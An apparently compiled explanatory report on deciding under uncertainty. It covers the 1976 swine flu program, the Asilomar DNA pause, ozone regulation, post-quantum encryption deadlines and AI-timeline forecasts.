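If the chance of a pandemic was 10%, early shots needed to save only 1,000 more lives than late ones, and a serious pandemic could easily have made that much difference. If the chance had fallen to 1 in 1,000 by October, after eight months without an outbreak, early shots would have needed to save 100,000 more lives, roughly as many as the 1957 pandemic killed in the United States. Nobody knew about the side effect in either month, but doctors knew that an injection given to 200 million people might have rare effects that no trial would reveal. Alexander opposed unnecessary injections for this reason.

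The strongest objection to waiting comes from *WHO Knows Best* (Dehner, 2010), a study of the World Health Organization's (WHO) response. Flu experts met for the WHO in Geneva on April 7 and 8 and considered nearly the same evidence, plus the results of a small British experiment in which researchers infected six volunteers, none of whom became seriously ill. Their first recommendation was that countries that made a vaccine store it in bulk and watch for further cases.

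This turned out to be the right advice, but Dehner argues that it would have failed in a real pandemic. In 1957 and 1968 the epidemic peaked less than six months after the virus was discovered, and the network for detecting outbreaks had large gaps. He thinks the experts played down the danger because most countries could not have made enough vaccine anyway. He notes that critics of the American program have made the opposite charge, that officials took the threat more seriously because they had the means to respond. On both accounts, what governments could do may have influenced their experts' forecasts.

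American skeptics told Neustadt and Fineberg that the country could have vaccinated everyone within two months of a new outbreak. That was optimistic, because it would have required about 25 million shots a week and the program never gave more than 6.4 million. Fear would have brought more people to the clinics, but a country that waited would probably have vaccinated many of them too late to protect them. It could have shortened the delay by putting the vaccine in vials and sending it to the states in advance, since vaccine stored in bulk took weeks to prepare.

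Early vaccination also needed more people to accept the vaccine than did. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet calculated in 1976 that, at a 10% chance of an epidemic, offering the vaccine to everyone would not produce the greatest net benefit. A program for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted. In August, 53% of Americans told Gallup they intended to get a shot, but fewer than a third of adults got one.

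Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the program, still defended it thirty years later. They argued that officials trying to prevent deaths should "err on the side of overreaction", though they conceded that the decision to start vaccinating because of Fort Dix alone deserved serious debate. They pointed out that in 1918 the virus had appeared in the spring but spread widely only in late summer. That was a good reason to order the vaccine in March and be ready by August, but by October, after late summer had passed without an outbreak, it was a reason to wait.

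Ordering the vaccine was therefore a reasonable precaution, but starting mass injections in October looks like an overreaction. Officials had good reason to expect criticism whatever they did. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, quotes an earlier surgeon general who predicted in 1957 that people would blame him for doing too much or too little. Still, a public trigger would have given Ford an honorable way to hold back, because he could have said the plan was working as intended.

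### Biologists pause their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result inside bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes the fear that genes for cancer or drug resistance might cross into new species and escape from the laboratory. Nobody had seen this happen, and estimating how likely it was required doing some of the experiments.

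In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, into bacteria. The signers admitted that the risks were potential, not demonstrated. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year to review the pause and decide what to do next. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause.

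In February 1975, about 150 scientists from many countries met with several lawyers and 16 journalists at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. The scientists disagreed about how dangerous recombinant DNA research was, but most agreed that it could resume if each experiment had safeguards in proportion to its estimated risk. One safeguard was to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended starting with strict standards and changing them as methods improved and scientists learned more about the risks.

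The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned these principles into rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of physical containment, from good practice at an ordinary laboratory bench (P1) to a sealed building with airlocks (P4). They also set three levels of biological containment, based on how weak the bacteria were, and banned a few kinds of experiment.

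The evidence then became more reassuring. At a 1977 workshop, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* bacteria was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes scientists added to it. NIH researchers also tried one of the feared experiments in a high-security laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the rules substantially from January 1979 and again over the next three years. By 1982 scientists could do most recombinant DNA work with ordinary precautions.

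### What the caution cost

The harm from this caution is hard to measure because most of it was delay. The full pause lasted seven months and covered only two kinds of experiment. Research on tumor viruses was affected most, because hardly any laboratory could meet the strict requirements until the 1979 revision, about four and a half years after the letter. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory, where contamination ruined the experiment. The company Genentech instead built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules restricted much less, and announced that September that bacteria had made human insulin. American regulators approved the drug in 1982.

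The rules slowed some research by months and some by several years, but they did not stop the biotechnology industry from growing. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, soon regretted signing the 1974 letter and thought the rules were a waste of time and money. He was probably right that the danger was small, because scientists later did many thousands of the same experiments under much looser rules without causing an epidemic. The absence of accidents under the earlier, strict rules is weaker evidence, because those rules might have prevented them.

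Other critics objected to who had made the decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. The organizers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. Some of those involved, or their universities, also had a financial interest in the technique. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the pause. NIH both funded and regulated the research, and companies could choose whether to follow its rules.

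Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that outsiders could judge the question too. In 1976 the city council stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents from outside the field. After months of hearings, the panel let the research go ahead under the NIH rules with a few additions. This suggests the scientists' safety rules were not merely self-serving. But the panel also considered only safety, so its approval did not address the complaint about what Asilomar had left out. When Health Secretary Joseph Califano approved the relaxed rules in 1978, he added more people from outside science to the committee that advised NIH.

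### Ozone estimates fall while the hole grows

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) might damage the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The theory was plausible, but nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

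The National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs at about the same rate. Its estimates were about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. The theory changed little, but chemists kept remeasuring the reaction speeds, and small corrections to them changed the estimates considerably.

The American government first restricted CFCs where doing so would cost least, in spray cans. In 1976 an academy committee advised waiting up to two years for better measurements before regulating the gases. Within weeks, federal regulators announced that they would phase them out of most spray cans, and the ban took effect in 1978. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, but Americans would have lost very little if the theory had turned out to be wrong, because other propellants were cheaper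 and many consumers had already stopped buying the cans. Regulators exempted essential products such as asthma inhalers and left refrigerators alone, because CFCs had no good substitute in them.

The next step took much longer. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on other uses of CFCs, but the Reagan administration shelved the plan. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, mostly stopped looking for substitutes. As the estimates of damage fell, few people pressed for more action, and by the mid-1980s world production of CFCs was growing again.

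In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. The models covered reactions between gases but left out those on the surface of ice particles in very cold clouds, which turned out to be crucial over Antarctica. The ozone hole was already forming when the academy published its 1984 estimate, the lowest of the four.

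### A treaty designed to be revised

When governments negotiated limits on CFCs in 1986 and 1987, scientists did not know what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, while others suggested changes in the winds or the effects of solar activity. The negotiators decided to base the treaty on the broader forecast that growing CFC emissions would eventually thin the ozone layer worldwide, not on the hole. The United States wanted to phase out almost all CFCs, but the European Community at first wanted little more than a limit on production.

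Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. The treaty was a compromise that froze the use of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and required a 50% cut by 1998. It also limited halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers, and gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply.

While diplomats were finishing the text of the Montreal Protocol, scientists were flying instruments into the ozone hole from southern Chile. They found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose sharply, and they announced the first results two weeks after the protocol was signed. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over North America and Europe. Later that month DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

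The treaty set rules for how governments would use such evidence. It required expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the costs by 1990, and at least every four years after that. Governments would then decide whether to change the limits. For chemicals already on the list, a large enough majority could tighten the limits for every member without each country having to ratify the change. Adding a new chemical still required ratification.

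The first panels reported in 1989 that the agreed cuts were too small. Because CFCs last a long time, chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country obeyed the treaty. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000, added other chemicals to the treaty and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Two years later they brought the deadline for rich countries forward from 2000 to 1996.

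The review clause was only one reason governments tightened the limits. The Antarctic evidence was alarming, DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, and there were few large producers to persuade. Given these conditions, governments would probably have tightened the limits even without the clause. But because they already had panels at work, a date for a decision and a voting rule, the new limits came less than three years after the first ones.

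### Which mistakes could be undone

| | Swine flu | Recombinant DNA | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages | Officials approved vaccine production and mass vaccination together | A pause, a conference, then graded rules | Spray cans, then a 50% cut, then a phase-out |
| Cost of undoing the precaution | Low for stored vaccine; nobody could undo an injection | Low | Low for spray cans, higher for new factories and equipment |
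| What waiting could make irreversible | Early spread of a pandemic | Escape of a dangerous organism | Decades of ozone loss |
| Planned review | None with stated criteria | A meeting within months, then regular revisions | By 1990, then at least every four years |
| Effect of new evidence | A side effect ended the program; months without cases had not | Looser rules | Tighter limits |

Acting in stages can mean acting early. One CFC common in the 1980s stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average, so half of any amount released would still be there about 70 years later. A government could lift a ban on a spray can propellant the following year if it proved harmless, but it could not remove gas already released. That favored early limits even when the estimates were low. With swine flu, the government could store vaccine but could not take back an injection, which favored making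 the vaccine early and using it only if the disease returned.

A scheduled review can also produce a worse decision. If the Montreal Protocol had existed in 1984, a review that relied only on the latest estimate might have relaxed the limits just as the ozone hole was forming. The estimate had been as high as 16.5% five years earlier, and such an unstable figure was a poor reason to loosen rules on a gas that stays in the atmosphere for a century. NIH had better grounds for relaxing its rules, because researchers had directly tested one of the experiments people feared most, and the agency could tighten the rules again if something went wrong.

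## Working back from lead times: quantum computers and encryption

Once a spy has copied an encrypted message, nobody can take it back, and the spy can keep it until someone builds a quantum computer that can read it. Experts disagree by decades about when that will happen, but several governments have set deadlines for replacing the encryption.

### Why a quantum computer could read old messages

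*Public-key encryption* lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, a widely used system, a computer multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to lock a message, but unlocking it requires the two primes. The product usually has 617 digits, and nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to find the primes of a number that large.

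In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could find a large number's prime factors by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, you divide 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2 and so on, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, 2² is 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the prime factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It can process the whole pattern so that the wrong lengths cancel out and the right one remains. A version of the method breaks elliptic-curve encryption, which protects much of the web.

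Computers encrypt most of a message with a single shared key, a method much less vulnerable to quantum computers than public-key encryption. But two computers usually agree on that key through public-key encryption, so a spy who has recorded the whole exchange could later use a quantum computer to work out the key and read everything. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

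No existing quantum computer is close to breaking elliptic-curve encryption. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the danger to the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum, estimates that this would take between 500,000 and 320 million physical qubits. The best machines of 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200. The highest estimate is 640 times the lowest, which helps explain why experts give such different dates. The estimates depend on designs that nobody has built, as did the first estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb.

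### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to three numbers. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to switch to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until a suitable quantum computer exists. An organization that starts switching today will go on sending some data under the old encryption for *y* years. The last of that data must then stay secret for another *x* years. Some of it will therefore be exposed if

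*x* + *y* > *z*.

Under the same rule, the latest safe starting date is the year the machine arrives minus both *x* and *y*. The table compares an early forecast of 2035 with a late one of 2050, using a switching time of six years.

| Data | Years it must stay secret | Latest start if the machine arrives in 2035 | Latest start if it arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login code | 0 | 2029 | 2044 |
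| Bid for a contract | 5 | 2024 | 2039 |
| Business records | 10 | 2019 | 2034 |
| Name of an intelligence source | 25 | 2004 | 2019 |

For the intelligence source, both dates have passed, so the government should start now whichever forecast is right. For login codes, neither date has passed, so the switch can wait a little under either forecast. For an organization that starts in 2027, the two forecasts support different decisions only for data that must stay secret for between two and 17 years. The organization will finish in 2033, so a machine in 2035 would expose anything that must stay secret for more than two years, and a machine in 2050 would expose anything that must stay secret for more than 17.

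Starting late is still worthwhile. Nobody can protect messages that spies have already copied, but finishing a year sooner protects another year's worth of new ones.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, have a different deadline. A forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so most signatures only need to be switched before the machine arrives. The exceptions are signatures checked by devices that nobody can update. A satellite that will accept only one kind of signature for 15 years needs the new kind at launch.

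The inequality treats *z* as a known number, but experts can offer only probabilities. It also leaves out the cost of switching, the value of the data and the chance that anyone is collecting it. An organization needs all of these to decide how likely an early machine must be before it is worth guarding against.

### What 26 experts expect

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organization that studies financial risk, publishes the longest-running survey on the question. The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (March 2026), gives an average chance of 28% to 49% that a quantum computer able to break RSA with a 617-digit number in under 24 hours will exist within ten years, and 51% to 70% within fifteen.

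The experts disagree much more widely than these ranges show. Each expert chose a band of probability, such as 30% to 70%, and the ranges run from the average of the bottoms of those bands to the average of the tops. Ivezic's (2026) review of the survey gives enough of the counts to work out how the 26 experts answered the ten-year question. Seven put the chance at 5% or less, six between 5% and 30%, seven between 30% and 70%, and six above 70%. An average near 40% hides this almost even spread from "very unlikely" to "likely". The experts agree much more about the longer term, since 24 of them gave at least even odds within 20 years.

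The ten-year average has risen since the 2024 edition, also by Mosca and Piani, which put it between 19% and 34%. Some of that rise may come from a change in who answered. The survey had 37 respondents in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 26 in 2025, and two or three different answers can noticeably move the average in a group that small. None of the 2025 respondents was based in China.

Some of the rise probably reflects real progress. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking RSA would take 20 million physical qubits. By May 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, had cut the estimate to under a million. After the survey closed, another group proposed a design that would need fewer than 100,000, though only on aggressive assumptions. Ivezic argues that a yearly opinion poll is too slow to follow these changes and that people should track the engineering instead. Engineering measures do not give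 a date either, because someone still has to guess how quickly the machines will grow.

The people closest to the question also have a commercial interest in it. Mosca and Piani work for evolutionQ, which sells products that protect against quantum computers, as the Global Risk Institute's 2024 report discloses. Ivezic runs a consulting firm in the same business. *Quantum Horizon* centers its forecast later, in the 2040s, but the difference doesn't affect what to do about a secret that must last 25 years.

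### Deadlines that do not depend on one forecast

| Government | Deadline |
|---|---|
| United States, civilian agencies | Most sensitive systems: new encryption for exchanging keys by the end of 2030, new signatures by the end of 2031 |
| United States, national security systems | All new purchases from January 1, 2027 |
| Britain | Highest-priority systems by January 1, 2031; everything by 2035 |
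| European Union | Member states start by the end of 2026; critical infrastructure by the end of 2030 |

The biggest change in 2026 came in the United States, where President Trump's June order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), set the dates for civilian agencies to switch to quantum-resistant encryption. The federal target had been 2035, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). If a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 2035, finishing the switch that year would leave the last messages sent under the old encryption exposed almost immediately. Finishing at the end of 2030 would keep the last such messages secret for about four years. If the machine arrives in 2050, the earlier finish matters only for secrets that must last longer than about 15 years.

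The order says that adversaries may be collecting data now to decrypt later, and it gives agencies an extra year for signatures, which fits the reasoning above. It also directs officials to propose a rule requiring government contractors to comply by the end of 2030. The order gives no expected date for a quantum computer. Officials did not need to decide which of the 26 experts was right, because almost all of the experts' forecasts lead to the same advice for the government's longest-lived secrets.

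On December 2, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called for urgent action but kept its 2031 deadline, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. The EU's dates are recommendations from a roadmap that member states agreed in 2025.

### A different threat arrives first

On December 2, 2026, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new encryption. In a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The statement said these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". In its own notice that day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*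 (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions. The warnings rattled markets, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending*.

Three days later the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses do not affect the new American standards. Both are bringing forward their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

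The survey asked only about quantum computers, so it did not cover this possibility. In Mosca's inequality, *z* should be the time until *anyone* can break the encryption by *any* method. Suppose the chance of a suitable quantum computer within ten years is 28%, and there is an independent 10% chance of a practical attack with ordinary computers. The chance of at least one is then 1 − 0.72 × 0.90, or about 35%. A forecast of one danger will be too low if it is used for all the dangers that the same measure guards against.

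Preparing for quantum computers helped against the new threat because the replacements already existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had asked cryptographers for designs in 2016 and published the first three standards in 2024. If it had waited for experts to agree on when quantum computers would arrive, the companies would have been reporting weaknesses with no tested standard to switch to.

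This was partly by design, because NIST wanted algorithms that ordinary computers could not break either, and it looked for ones based on different mathematics. But nobody had planned for AI to find weaknesses in the old algorithms at this point. The episode is also not evidence for or against the quantum forecasts, so a machine in 2035 is no more likely than it was in November. While the companies withhold the details, outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are or how much time the early preparation has saved.

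On November 30 Anthropic published separate results, also found with AI, about *lattices*, the mathematical structures behind two of the new standards. They include a new way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would currently need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether that will endanger the standards. The month's findings could easily have been reversed, with the serious weakness in the new algorithms and the minor one in the old. Organizations that had switched completely would then have been worse off.

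### The case against moving early

In 2024 the White House estimated that moving the federal government's priority systems to quantum-resistant encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. That is roughly $700 million a year, while the government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology. But the estimate was based on the old 2035 target. Switching faster means replacing more equipment before it wears out, and the June order includes no new estimate and no funding for agencies. Companies, hospitals and local governments would have to pay for their own systems, and some have more pressing security problems.

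The new algorithms also need more data. A common elliptic-curve public key is 32 bytes, while a public key for the recommended version of ML-KEM, the main new standard for exchanging keys, is 1,184 bytes. A laptop can easily handle this, but a smart card or a remote sensor may not be able to.

New encryption standards have been tested against attack for less time than older ones. In July 2022 NIST chose an algorithm called SIKE for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru at the University of Leuven broke one version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. An organization that had adopted SIKE early to protect itself from future quantum computers would have exposed its messages to anyone with an ordinary computer.

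A sound algorithm can still fail because of a mistake in the software. In 2023 researchers found several programs for Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM, whose running time varied slightly with the secret key. An attacker who could measure those times precisely might recover the key. Programmers fixed the flaw, but they are likely to make more mistakes when rushing to meet a deadline. Even the Global Risk Institute, which has warned about quantum computers since 2019, wrote in its *2023 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* that organizations should carry out the switch "carefully and not rushed".

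The companies' new plans could weaken the case for starting years in advance, at least for login codes and most signatures. If Anthropic and OpenAI can switch in well under a year, others might be able to wait for a clear sign that the danger is near and then move quickly. But waiting would not protect long-lived secrets, because spies would already have copied them by then. It also depends on seeing the sign in time, and most of the survey respondents who answered a question about secret research thought it could bring the machine forward by two years or more. Two rich young companies with modern software can probably also switch much faster than a government whose systems include decades-old equipment.

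Most of these objections bear more on how to switch than on whether to start. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine algorithms based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. If an organization had combined SIKE with elliptic-curve encryption, its messages would still have been as safe as with elliptic-curve encryption alone. CIRG also recommends designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace an algorithm that fails. Hybrids add some complexity and therefore some risk of mistakes, but they make the safety of an early switch depend much less on one new standard.

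In December the British agency told organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up their switch to new encryption, while its chief executive advised "a measured approach" for most other users. This distinction follows from Mosca's inequality, because an organization with only short-lived secrets gains little from starting in 2027 instead of 2029 if quantum computers are the only danger. The December discoveries weaken the case for a measured approach, since nobody outside the two companies and the governments they have briefed can say how soon the new weaknesses will matter. In either case, an inventory of where an organization uses the old encryption is worth making now, because it costs little compared with replacing the systems and no switch can start without it.

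## What AI surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms say, and how accurate they have been

The 26 quantum experts all answered a question about the same machine, which could break a particular kind of cryptographic key in under 24 hours. AI forecasters don't share a definition of human-level AI, and their dates for it range from 2027 to 2116.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of experts and *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The panel's latest forecasts of when AGI will arrive are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).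 In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress.

| Forecaster | Asked in | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
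| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI | 2027 |

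### Why researchers answered both 2047 and 2116

Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 69 years between the researchers' two dates, 2047 and 2116, are not a prediction of how long employers will take to use machines that can do everything. Sarma and colleagues wrote in a RAND study that the later date requires economic deployment, which the questionnaire excluded. Language models drafted most of that study, and people then checked it.

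An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why it is so much later, but the two questions were set up differently. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest case may have pushed their answers later. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

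The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of the event within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2040 (17 years away) in the first group and 2057 (34 years away) in the second. Sarma and colleagues put this kind of effect at ten to 15 years, which is slightly too low for the gap here.

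Grace and colleagues produced a single date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047, but this doesn't mean that many researchers expect that date. If half of a group were sure of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average would be 50% from 2030 to 2100. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, which runs the survey, strongly recommends showing the range of individual answers and more tentatively suggests treating the two questions as one.

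A smaller survey a year earlier had produced a date of 2060, 13 years later than the 2047 estimate. Between the two surveys, researchers' dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling LEGO from instructions, moved only one year earlier on average. If researchers had simply come to think that progress was about 10% faster, their estimates would have moved roughly one year earlier for a task ten years away and about four years earlier for a goal 38 years away, which leaves most of the 13-year shift unexplained. ChatGPT came out during that time, and it may have changed how researchers felt about the distant future more than it changed their views on particular abilities.

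Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In all three surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected human-level machines significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies, but 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers are worth listening to because they see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at companies trying to build AGI.

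### What the panel's 2050 date means

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people about once a month for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. Of the 277 experts who answered one early survey, only 63 were computer scientists, while 97 worked at policy research organizations.

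In the survey of April and May 2026, AGI meant an AI system on the market that could outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The benchmark was human performance in 2025, and the system could cost no more than five times as much as human labor. A footnote in the institute's summary describes a different test, beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

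The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this would happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Quoting 2050 as the even-chance date leaves out the 20% chance that it would not happen before 2100. Multiplying the two sets of answers gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from different questions do not combine exactly.

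The panel's AGI should be easier to build than the machines in Grace and colleagues' survey, because it needs no robots, can fail at a tenth of the tasks and can cost more than a person. Yet the panel's date is three years later than the survey's, even though its members had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The panel includes many economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than computer scientists do. Waiting for most of the panel to agree would also add some time.

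The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), divides the spread of forecasts into two parts. One is each expert's own uncertainty, and the other is disagreement between experts. In symbols, if expert *i* has a mean forecast *m* and a variance *v*,

total variance = average of *v* + variance of *m* across experts.

The variance within a typical expert's forecast and the variance between experts are about equal, so the standard deviation for the whole panel is about √2, or 1.4, times that of a typical member. If one expert's forecast has a standard deviation of ten years, the panel's is about 14. A minister who consults a single well-chosen expert will see only about 70% of the panel's spread, even though that expert is honest about their uncertainty.

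The institute also misreported one of its first questions, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. The question asked experts to predict what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match. The average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, and the institute reported these as the chances experts gave each scenario. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the error. Someone certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23% even though they gave rapid progress no chance. The institute corrected its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

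The same critique cites an earlier survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered as "1 in X" and saw the odds of other events as examples. Few people are used to working with very small probabilities, so forecasts of rare disasters probably depend more on wording than forecasts of dates do.

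Later LEAP surveys have asked about the consequences of AI and have not produced a new date for AGI. The experts expect faster progress to increase both the risks and the benefits. In May and June 2026, for the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the next survey, held in June and July for the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert put American life expectancy in 2100 at 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

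### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

A forecasting platform is a website that combines many people's probability estimates, and Metaculus is one of the best known. Anyone can join, so its forecasters are self-selected. The combined forecast gives more weight to recent predictions. Since 2020, Metaculus has had two main questions about AGI.

The "weak" version requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The same system must also do well on a test of common-sense language and on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "strong" version requires a system to pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, score highly on academic and programming questions, and assemble a complicated model car. Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that forecasts for such thresholds, including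 the version that needs robotics, had moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, which suggests a date around 2030.

A system could meet the weak test long before it could do most office jobs, so a Metaculus user who expects the test to be met soon need not disagree with a LEAP expert who says 2050. The strong test, however, might remain unmet after AI had transformed most desk work if robots were slow to learn to build model cars.

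The AI Futures Project starts with a mathematical model of AI progress, then adjusts the results by judgment. It made its November forecast in response to new evidence from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speedup by November at less than 4%.

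They then used several methods to make new forecasts of when a company would prefer AI researchers to the best human team. Extending the recent improvement in AI systems' research judgment gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and reports from staff on how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched METR's new estimate, the median was February 2027. The median was later when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May. All the authors now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

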